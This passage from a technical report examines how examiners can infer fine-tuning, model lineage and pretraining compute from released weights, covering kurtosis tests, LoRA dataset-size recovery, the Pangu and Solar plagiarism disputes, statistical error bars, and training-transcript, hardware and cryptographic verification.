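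To find which of two linked models was the parent, they used kurtosis, an average of fourth powers that is sensitive to outliers and scaled to equal 3 for a bell curve. In their experiments, kurtosis rose almost steadily during pretraining and fell almost steadily during fine-tuning, so in a fine-tuning link the parent is the model with the higher kurtosis. They also tried variance, skewness and entropy, but only kurtosis moved consistently in one direction within each stage.

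They suggest that a specialized model needs less varied weights than a general one. Dilution may also contribute, because adding a bell-shaped update that is unrelated to the old weights divides the excess kurtosis (the amount above 3) by (1 + ρ²)², whatever the update was for.

They tested the method mostly on image classifiers, and counted a link as correct only if both the pair and its direction were right.

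| Models | Links recovered correctly |
|---|---|
| LoRA with varying ranks | 100% |
| LoRA with one fixed rank | 96% |
| Full fine-tuning | 94% |
| A mixture of both | 83–90% |
| Five generations, 121 models | 79% |
| Five public versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator | 3 of 4 links |

The method also stayed accurate when the models were altered. Deleting 90 percent of the weights lowered accuracy by 4 percent, and quantizing half of the models lowered it by less than 1 percent. The error on Stable Diffusion came from the distance measure, which led the method to label version 1.4 a descendant of version 1.3 when the two are siblings.

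For an examiner, the method's more serious limits come from the information it requires. It needs the related models to compare. The researchers also supplied the number of families and whether each model belonged to the pretraining or the fine-tuning stage, because the interpretation of kurtosis reverses between the two. An examiner wouldn't know the stage if a developer passed off a fine-tuned model as a base model. Most of the tests also used image models, whereas some language models have a few extreme weights that could dominate the kurtosis.

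### When only the final model is available

Most of these signs can't be detected without a related model for comparison. The intruder test compares the model with its base. An examiner could look for isolated strong directions in the final model alone, but pretraining creates many strong directions too. Kurtosis also needs a comparison. An update that is 10 percent the size of the weights and unrelated to them lowers their excess kurtosis by about 2 percent. An examiner could detect that drop only by comparing the model with its parent, since Horwitz and colleagues warn that unrelated models can have very different scores.

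Narrow fine-tuning, for example on a single topic, might also shift a model's activations in a consistent direction, even on unrelated text. But to detect the shift, an examiner would need to know what the activations were before fine-tuning.

Sometimes the examiner can reconstruct the missing base model. Horwitz and others recovered a model's original weights from several LoRA fine-tunes of it. This works because each fine-tuned matrix differs from the same unknown matrix by a low-rank matrix. The method doesn't help if the developer released only one model or used full fine-tuning.

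A developer may also publish the LoRA matrices as a separate file, which discloses the fine-tuning and may reveal how much data was used. Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on image sets of different sizes and computed the singular values of each LoRA matrix. To estimate the dataset size for a new model, they find, for each layer, the known model with the most similar singular values, then take the most common dataset size among these matches. Their baseline does the same with only the Frobenius norm.

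| Images in the fine-tune | Possible answers | Accuracy by chance | Norm only | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 6 | 17% | 65% | 69% |
| 1 to 50 | 6 | 17% | 85% | 86% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 5 | 20% | 87% | 92% |

Most wrong answers were close to the correct one. In the middle range the average error was 1.5 images, and a version trained on only one image collection per size still reached about 80 percent accuracy. On Stable Diffusion 2, a separately pretrained model, accuracy in that range fell to 77 percent.

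The classifier achieved these figures when choosing among only five or six sizes, using known models that shared the unknown model's training protocol. The signal depends on that shared protocol. With everything else fixed, smaller datasets gave larger updates, which Salama and colleagues attributed to overfitting. But in Altaf's experiments on text, more optimizer steps also gave larger updates, so an examiner who doesn't know how many steps the developer took can't tell a small dataset from a long run. No one has shown that the method works for language models, whose fine-tuning data runs to millions of tokens.

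### The Pangu and Solar disputes

In July 2025, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* used statistics like these to argue that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE descended from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Huawei denied this. The paper computed the standard deviation of each of the four attention matrices in every layer, normalized the results, and compared the profiles across 14 models from several families.

A profile like this can compare models whose matrices have different shapes, which the cosine can't, and it might still match after so much further training that individual weights no longer do. But it discards nearly all the information in the weights. It reduces a 48-layer model to 192 numbers, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values. Two profiles that both rise steadily with depth will correlate strongly even if the models are unrelated. The size of the weights also depends on the learning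 rate and weight decay, so a match may mean that two developers used similar recipes. Ruling this out requires comparing unrelated models with similar recipes, but most models in the comparison set are from the Qwen and Llama families, and models within a family share much more than a recipe.

The other dispute ended quickly, and the accuser was wrong. On 30 December 2025 the South Korean company Upstage released Solar Open 100B, its entry in a government programme that required teams to build their models from scratch. On 1 January, Ko Suk-hyun, the head of another start-up, Sionic AI, claimed that it was a fine-tuned copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. His evidence was the similarity between the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the numbers passing between layers to keep them in a steady range. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy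 Settled* reports the claimed similarity as 96.8 percent. According to Dong-Ilbo's *위기에 더욱 빛난 ‘업스테이지’, 표절 의혹의 전말과 시사점에 대하여* (2026), a detailed Korean account, Ko gave a cosine similarity of 0.989 and said that independent models should score about 0.38.

The cosine works on ordinary weight matrices because their entries average about zero. LayerNorm weights start at 1 and tend to stay near it. If two unrelated sets of weights both have average μ and standard deviation s, their cosine is about

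μ² / (μ² + s²)

With μ = 1 and s = 0.1, the expected cosine is 0.990, so a cosine of 0.989 is about what two unrelated models would be expected to have. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, pointed out that other models, such as Llama-3-8B, also score 99 percent. Cho Kyunghyun of New York University recommended the Pearson correlation instead, which subtracts the average from each set of weights before comparing them. Dong-A Ilbo reports that the similarity on that measure was close to zero.

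Ko also found that layers at the same depth in the two models resembled each other more than different layers within one model did, and he saw no reason for this unless one model came from the other. But unrelated models could show the same pattern if the ratio of spread to average in LayerNorm weights varies with depth in the same way in most models. If that ratio is c₁ in one set of weights and c₂ in another, unrelated set, their cosine is about 1/√((1 + c₁²)(1 + c₂²)). Two late layers with ratios of 0.1 would have a cosine of 0.99, while one of those layers and an early layer with a ratio of 2 would have a cosine of 0.44. The press reports don't make clear whether this explains all of Ko's result.

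The LayerNorm weights also made up only about 400,000 of Solar's roughly 100 billion weights (0.0004 percent). Ko's explanation for the rest was that Upstage had retrained the embeddings, the attention matrices and the expert layers. Removing every trace of GLM from those large matrices would have taken a lot of retraining. Altaf's specialist models had updates about as large as the weights themselves and still had cosines of at least 0.20 with their bases. Retraining that much would have been closer to pretraining a new model than to fine-tuning an old one.

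Lim Sung-bin, a statistician at Korea University, proposed a better test, quoted in 심's newspaper report *업스테이지 ‘중국 AI 모델 복사’ 주장에 “검증하겠다”*. He said the analysis should compare variances and absolute differences, and that outliers in the same positions in both models would be grounds for suspicion.

Ko's analysis lacked a comparison with models known to be unrelated. Suppose an examiner computes the same statistic for the suspect pair and for k comparable, unrelated pairs. If the suspect pair is also unrelated, the chance that it scores higher than all the others is 1/(k + 1). Getting the risk of a false accusation below 1 percent therefore takes at least 100 unrelated pairs, and more in practice because pairs that share a model aren't independent. Showing that a score is ordinary takes far fewer, and one or two unrelated models were enough to discredit the claim about Solar.

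On 2 January, Upstage showed its training checkpoints and logged loss curve at a public session. It also said Solar's vocabulary shared only about 40 percent of its tokens with GLM's, whereas related models usually share 70 percent or more. Ko apologized. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions*, describes the dispute as ending with a public apology and technical verification, although KoreaTechDesk reports that the science ministry planned another round of checks. The strongest evidence in Upstage's favour was its training records, which an examiner with only the finished weights would not have had.

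Some kinds of borrowing would not show up in any of these weight tests. ZDNet Korea's *뿔난 업스테이지, '솔라 오픈 100B' 中 모델 파생 의혹에 공개 검증 '맞불'* reports cautions that shared architectures, data, training recipes and distillation can produce statistical similarities between models. A distilled model could learn a great deal from another company's model and still have a cosine of zero with it.

### Why purpose is harder to show than fine-tuning

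An examiner who has the right base model can easily detect a fine-tune, because the only alternative to rule out is that nobody changed the weights. To show why somebody changed them, the examiner has to rule out every other reason for making a similar change. Updates made for different reasons can look almost the same, as they did in Altaf's preference training with real and half-swapped labels. An examiner could have told those two models apart by testing their behavior, but not by studying their updates.

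The examiner also can't infer a developer's purpose from a model's behaviour when one change has two uses. Training a model to withstand 4-bit rounding makes it easier to run on a phone, and also makes quantization loss a poor guide to its training compute. Both effects come from the same update, so the examiner can't tell from the weights which one the developer wanted. The examiner can check the developer's explanation against facts outside the weights, such as whether the company released a 4-bit version, and whether it did so before anyone asked about the model's compute.

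## Combining signatures into one estimate

To estimate how long a developer pretrained a model, the examiner needs to combine several signatures, each with its own errors, into one estimate of D with an error bar. The examiner can't work out the length of pretraining just from knowing that somebody fine-tuned the model.

### Fitting the estimate to reference models

The examiner can calibrate several signatures at once by regression, which uses the reference models to find the constants a, b₁, b₂ and so on that best fit

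log₁₀ D = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + c log₁₀ N

where each x is one signature, such as the logarithm of the quantization loss at 4 bits. Putting the unknown model's measurements into the formula gives an estimate of log₁₀ D. The fit uses logarithms because errors in D multiply. An error of 0.5 in log₁₀ D is a factor of 3.2 in either direction.

The examiner sets the error bar by measuring how badly the formula predicts reference models left out of the fit. It is best to leave out whole families at a time. If the examiner fits the formula to some OLMo models and tests it on another, the fit already reflects the Allen Institute's training recipe, so the error will look smaller than it would for a model from a developer not in the fit.

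Regression also pulls estimates towards the average of the reference models, more strongly when the signatures are noisy. Suppose the references average 3 trillion tokens on the log scale and the signatures explain half of the variation in log D. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens would then get an average estimate of about 9.5 trillion, which favours a developer who declares too little. The examiner can avoid the pull by fitting each signature as a function of D and inverting the fit, as in the earlier sections, but the estimates then scatter more widely.

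Good reference models are scarce. Researchers who study trained weights as data have built collections of networks with known histories, called model zoos. Some zoos hold thousands of models, but those listed in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) contain mostly networks of two or three layers. For language models with billions of parameters, the examiner would have to rely on a few open families such as Pythia, OLMo 2 and SmolLM3, each of which adds only about one training recipe to the fit.

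### How much a second signature helps

Suppose each signature alone gives log₁₀ D with a standard error of σ = 0.5. This figure is an assumption, but a plausible one, since the two 160-million-parameter models with the same quantization loss and very different token counts already implied an error of at least 0.46 for one of them. If the examiner averages n such estimates, and the errors of any two have correlation r, the standard error of the average is

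σ × √((1 + (n − 1)r)/n)

With two signatures and independent errors, this is 0.35. If 80 percent of the error variance comes from a shared recipe that pushes both estimates the same way, r is 0.8 and the result is 0.47. The table shows what that means for a model whose estimate is 15 trillion tokens.

| Signatures averaged | Correlation of errors | Standard error in log₁₀ D | 95% interval for D, in trillions |
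|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | 0.50 | 1.6 to 143 |
| Two | 0 | 0.35 | 3.0 to 74 |
| Two | 0.8 | 0.47 | 1.8 to 128 |
| Five | 0.8 | 0.46 | 1.9 to 119 |
| Any number | 0.8 | at least 0.45 | 2.0 to 113 at best |

When the signatures' errors are correlated, adding more signatures soon stops helping, because averaging can't remove an error they all share. For example, quantization loss and sensitivity to noise both depend on curvature, so a low peak learning rate raises both. The errors in text loss come more from the training data and should be more independent, but text loss is the signature that post-training disturbs most.

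Suppose a developer trains a 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens but declares only 4 trillion. The examiner sets the threshold for a challenge so that an honest developer has at most a 5 percent chance of being challenged. With two independent signatures, the examiner would catch the false declaration about half the time. With one signature, or two with correlated errors, the examiner would catch it about a third of the time. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 21 trillion tokens and declared at 15 trillion, the examiner would need a standard error below 0.09 to catch the false declaration at least half the time.

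A regression can sometimes do better than an average by using a poor signature to correct a good one. If signature A has an error of 0.3, signature B has an error of 0.6, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the best combination is 1.33A − 0.33B, with an error of 0.27. When B comes out higher than A, the recipe has probably pushed both up, so the formula moves the estimate down. This depends on the correlation being the same for the unknown model as for the references. If the errors were independent, the same formula would have an error of 0.45, worse than the 0.3 from using A alone.

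### When the signatures disagree

When two signatures share errors, their average is less precise, but a disagreement between them is more informative. The gap between the two estimates has a standard error of σ√(2(1 − r)), which is 0.71 for independent errors and 0.32 when r is 0.8. Estimates at least ten times apart would therefore occur for about one honest model in six with independent errors, but for only about one in 600 when r is 0.8.

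Fine-tuning can create gaps between estimates because it moves some signatures much more than others. After instruction tuning, the text loss of Qwen3-0.6B corresponds to about a billion tokens, while the same kind of tuning changes the estimate from the bulk of the spectrum by at most a factor of 1.4. An examiner who saw both estimates would know that at least one no longer reflected pretraining.

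Unusual training recipes can leave gaps too, even when they are honestly declared. Sharpness-aware and quantization-aware training, for example, can lower the estimate from quantization loss without a matching change in the estimate from text loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one declaration in 50 is false, that 80 percent of false declarations produce a large gap, and that 10 percent of honest ones do. Then only 14 percent of the models with a large gap have a false declaration. A gap is a reason to ask the developer a specific question, such as whether the model went through quantization-aware training, and to replace the reference models with better-matched ones.

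### Published estimators

Nobody seems to have published an estimator of pretraining compute that works from the weights alone, so there is no measured accuracy for one. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) describes the two usual methods: counting operations, as the 6ND formula does, or working from the hardware and the training time. Both need information about the training run that the weights don't contain.

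The closest experiment on training length used tiny networks. Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021), in *Hyper-Representations*, tried to predict from a network's weights how many epochs (passes over its training data) it had completed. In one collection of 1,000 networks with 100 parameters each, only the random seed varied. Their method explained 97 percent of the variation in epochs, and simple statistics such as the mean and variance of each layer's weights explained 96 percent. In a second collection, the activation function, initialization method and learning rate also varied, and their method explained only 17 percent. If the checkpoints were spread evenly over the 75 epochs of training, the typical error was about 4 epochs in the first collection and 20 in the second, compared with 22 for always guessing the middle.

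On four collections of image classifiers with about 5,000 parameters and varied recipes, the method explained 50 to 53 percent of the variation in epochs but 91 to 96 percent of the variation in accuracy. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) reports predicting accuracy from simple weight statistics with an R² above 0.98. So weights can predict how well a network performs even when they are a poor guide to how long it trained. Predictions also transferred badly between datasets. When Schürholt and colleagues predicted the gap between training and test accuracy, the rank correlation with the true gap was 0.35 to 0.56 for networks trained on the same dataset as the references, and −0.04 to 0.39 for networks trained on other datasets.

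Other researchers estimate properties of fine-tuning instead. For example, the LoRA classifier recovers the number of training images. Salama and colleagues list recovering the size of a pretraining dataset as an open problem that would need much larger datasets and matrices. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes a search for data that would fine-tune a model as effectively as the real data did. The search assumes that the base model, the optimizer and the number of training steps are known, but the number of steps is most of what a compute examiner wants to find out.

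### A developer who knows the test

The error bar from calibration applies to developers who chose their recipes for ordinary reasons, such as low loss or cheap inference. A developer who knows which measurements the examiner will take can choose a recipe that distorts the estimate. The relevant error is then the largest one among all the models that developer could produce with sacrifices they would accept, not the average over models from honest developers.

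A small change in training can make an estimator much less accurate. Salama and colleagues tested theirs against developers who flipped some of the training images horizontally, a routine step in image training, and its accuracy on sets of 1 to 50 images fell from 86 to 60 percent. Proof-of-Learning, a scheme published in 2021, also had weaknesses. It lets a developer show that they did the computation behind a model by handing over saved checkpoints, a few of which a checker retrains. By the end of 2022, three papers had described ways to forge the evidence or get past the checks.

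Three changes to the design should help in principle, though nobody seems to have tested any of them on estimates of training compute.

The examiner could set the error bar from the worst case. For each of k reference models, the examiner would make a range of fine-tuned variants (instruction tuning, LoRA, quantization-aware training and so on), compute the estimate for each variant, and record only the largest error. If the error bar is as wide as the largest of these k errors, a new model would fall outside it with a probability of at most 1/(k + 1), or 5 percent for 19 references. This holds only if the new model resembles the references and its developer did nothing that distorts the estimate more than the variants the examiner tried. Ten light fine-tunes of Llama-3-8B, on a billion tokens each, would take less than 0.1 percent of its pretraining compute, although longer phases of quantization-aware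 training would take far more.

Allowing for fine-tuning makes the error bar much wider. Quantization-aware training of Llama-2-7B made the estimate from 6-bit quantization loss almost nine times too low, a shift of 0.95 in log₁₀ D. Adding that shift to the usual margin for a standard error of 0.5 puts the 95 percent upper bound at 60 times the estimate.

The examiner could also keep the measurements secret, ideally by choosing them at random after receiving the weights. Suppose there are 20 possible probes, combining bit widths, rounding methods, noise levels and private texts, and a developer has prepared for five of them. If the examiner draws three, the chance that the developer has prepared for all three is under 1 percent. This assumes that preparing for one probe doesn't help with the others. But flattening the loss around the weights would reduce the damage from rounding and noise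 at every setting, so one change could cover most of the 20. The probes would also become less secret over time, because every examination reveals something about them to a developer.

Finally, the examiner could report a one-sided bound on D instead of a point estimate. A developer who has trained too much wants the model to look less trained, and the examiner can't prevent that. But an examiner who claims only that the model saw at least a certain number of tokens needs to allow just for changes that make a model look more trained. Let b be the largest such shift in log₁₀ D that light fine-tuning could cause. The bound is

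D ≥ D_est × 10^−(1.645σ + b)

where D_est is the estimate and the 1.645 gives 95 percent confidence. For text loss, b should be small, because light fine-tuning can hardly supply what trillions of tokens would have taught. Even with b = 0 and σ = 0.5, though, an estimate of 15.6 trillion tokens gives a bound of only 2.3 trillion, which doesn't contradict a declaration of 4 trillion. Such a bound protects honest developers who fine-tune their models but misses many false declarations.

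### Checking a training transcript

A developer can provide much better evidence by keeping records during training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, defines the Proof-of-Training-Data problem, in which a developer has to convince a checker that particular data produced a particular set of weights. The developer hands over a transcript containing the data, code, settings and intermediate checkpoints.

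The main check relies on the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For a passage d and a checkpoint W, they define memorization as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, the model's memorization of each segment of data was highest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on it, and then faded. If a developer fakes a checkpoint, for example by interpolating between two real ones, the peak is missing. Pythia models showed the same peaks, which seem to weaken late in training as the learning rate falls.

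The checker can also estimate an upper limit on how much of the declared data the developer skipped. It measures how much the memorization of each passage in a segment jumps across that segment, then counts the passages whose jump is below the 10th percentile for held-out text. If the developer had skipped the whole segment, about 10 percent of its passages would be below that threshold. If only 2 percent are, the developer skipped at most about 2/10, or 20 percent. In the GPT-2 experiments, this limit was close to the true value for honestly trained segments and distinguished them even from segments with small omissions.

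Two further rules make transcripts harder to forge. The developer must derive the initial weights and the data order from a cryptographic hash of the dataset, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit of the data. The checker also retrains any segment that looks suspicious. When run on 1 percent of the data, the new tests take 1.3 percent of the training compute, not counting any retraining.

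For a compute examiner, the most important lie is an undercount, where the developer leaves some of the training data out of the transcript. The memorization test can't detect this, because the checker doesn't have the missing passages. Choi and colleagues instead measured how far the weights moved between checkpoints. Adding 50 percent more text of the same kind to one segment, or 5 percent more of a different kind, made the movement visibly larger. A modest addition to a few segments would go undetected, but that matters less for estimating compute than for finding a hidden backdoor. A transcript showing 4 trillion of 15.6 trillion tokens would omit nearly three quarters of the data. If the developer had spread the omission through the run, retraining almost any segment should reveal it. The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance.

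*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) confirms that the earlier tests are unreliable for added data, and proposes a record that the training program writes as it runs. After every step, the program stores a hash of the data and a compressed fingerprint of the weights, made by projecting each weight matrix onto a few fixed directions. The program then replays a random 1 percent of the steps to check that the declared update produces the recorded result. A run with 300 false steps would have a 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, chance of escaping every replay, and a run with 1,000 false steps would almost never escape.

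The record added at most 19 percent to training time and 11 percent to memory use for a model with 2 billion parameters. Liu and Sharma also tested it against a trainer who could see the fingerprint. They tried to change a trained 100-million-parameter model's predictions on chosen text while leaving the fingerprint unchanged, and the check rejected every altered model they report. The practical version assumes that developers can't forge or take apart a scrambled program running on their own machines, but a state might be able to.

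### Evidence from hardware and cryptography

Training compute can also come from the chips:

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second. At full speed, the chips would need 27 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and at half speed 54 days. If an examiner knew the number of chips and the training dates, and knew that utilization was between 35 and 50 percent, the highest estimate would be 1.4 times the lowest. That range is far narrower than any interval in the table of combined signatures.

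It is hard to know what a data centre's chips were doing. In compute accounting, the operator declares every large use of its chips, a checker verifies some of these declarations by rerunning parts of the work, and the declared uses must together leave too little spare capacity for a hidden training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 operations might have used 1.5 × 10^25. Baker and colleagues would estimate the total from sensors, such as power meters, and would also need some way to establish that no undeclared data centre exists. They expect that developers could get around checks built into or attached to the chips until engineers improve those checks substantially.

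*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that a secure processor attached to each chip issue a receipt with every intermediate result, stating how much computation went into that result. Adding up the receipts back to the random starting weights would give the total for the finished model, as long as the system counts no computation twice.

A zero-knowledge proof would reveal less to the checker. It is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true, such as "this run used fewer than 10^25 operations", without showing them the data behind it. Existing systems are far too slow. An earlier estimate put them at about 500,000 times the computation of ordinary training. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a design that needs less computation. The developer publishes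 hashes of the data, architecture and starting weights before training, and hashes of intermediate results during it. An independent device records the traffic between machines. The developer then has to prove only randomly chosen steps.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2 to 10 percent overhead, mostly from making the chips' results exactly repeatable, and that a working demonstration could be ready within about three years. They also list thirteen unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres, all of which matter for the largest current models.

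### What weights add to the other evidence

When good hardware records exist, weights add almost no precision. Combining a hardware estimate with a weight-based estimate whose standard error is 0.5 in log₁₀ D lowers the hardware estimate's standard error only from 0.1 to 0.098. Weights are more useful where the other evidence is missing. Developers have to start keeping transcripts, training records, receipts and hashes before or during training, so these can't help with models that are already released or with developers who never agreed to keep them. Anyone can examine a published model's weights without its developer's cooperation.

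Hardware evidence from a declared data centre would miss any training the developer did in an undeclared one, but the weights would still reflect the whole run. Combining the two kinds of evidence can therefore expose omissions that neither would reveal alone, though only large ones.

Weights may help most when the developer declares the full recipe, because reference models trained with it would remove much of the error that the signatures share. If they removed all of the shared 80 percent in the earlier example, each signature's error would fall from 0.5 to 0.22, and the average of two would have an error of 0.16. The examiner would then have a 98 percent chance of catching the declaration of 4 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion, but only about a 25 percent chance of catching the declaration of 15 trillion instead of 21 trillion. These are best cases, because small reference models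 are an imperfect guide to large ones, and a developer who lies about the token count might also lie about the recipe.
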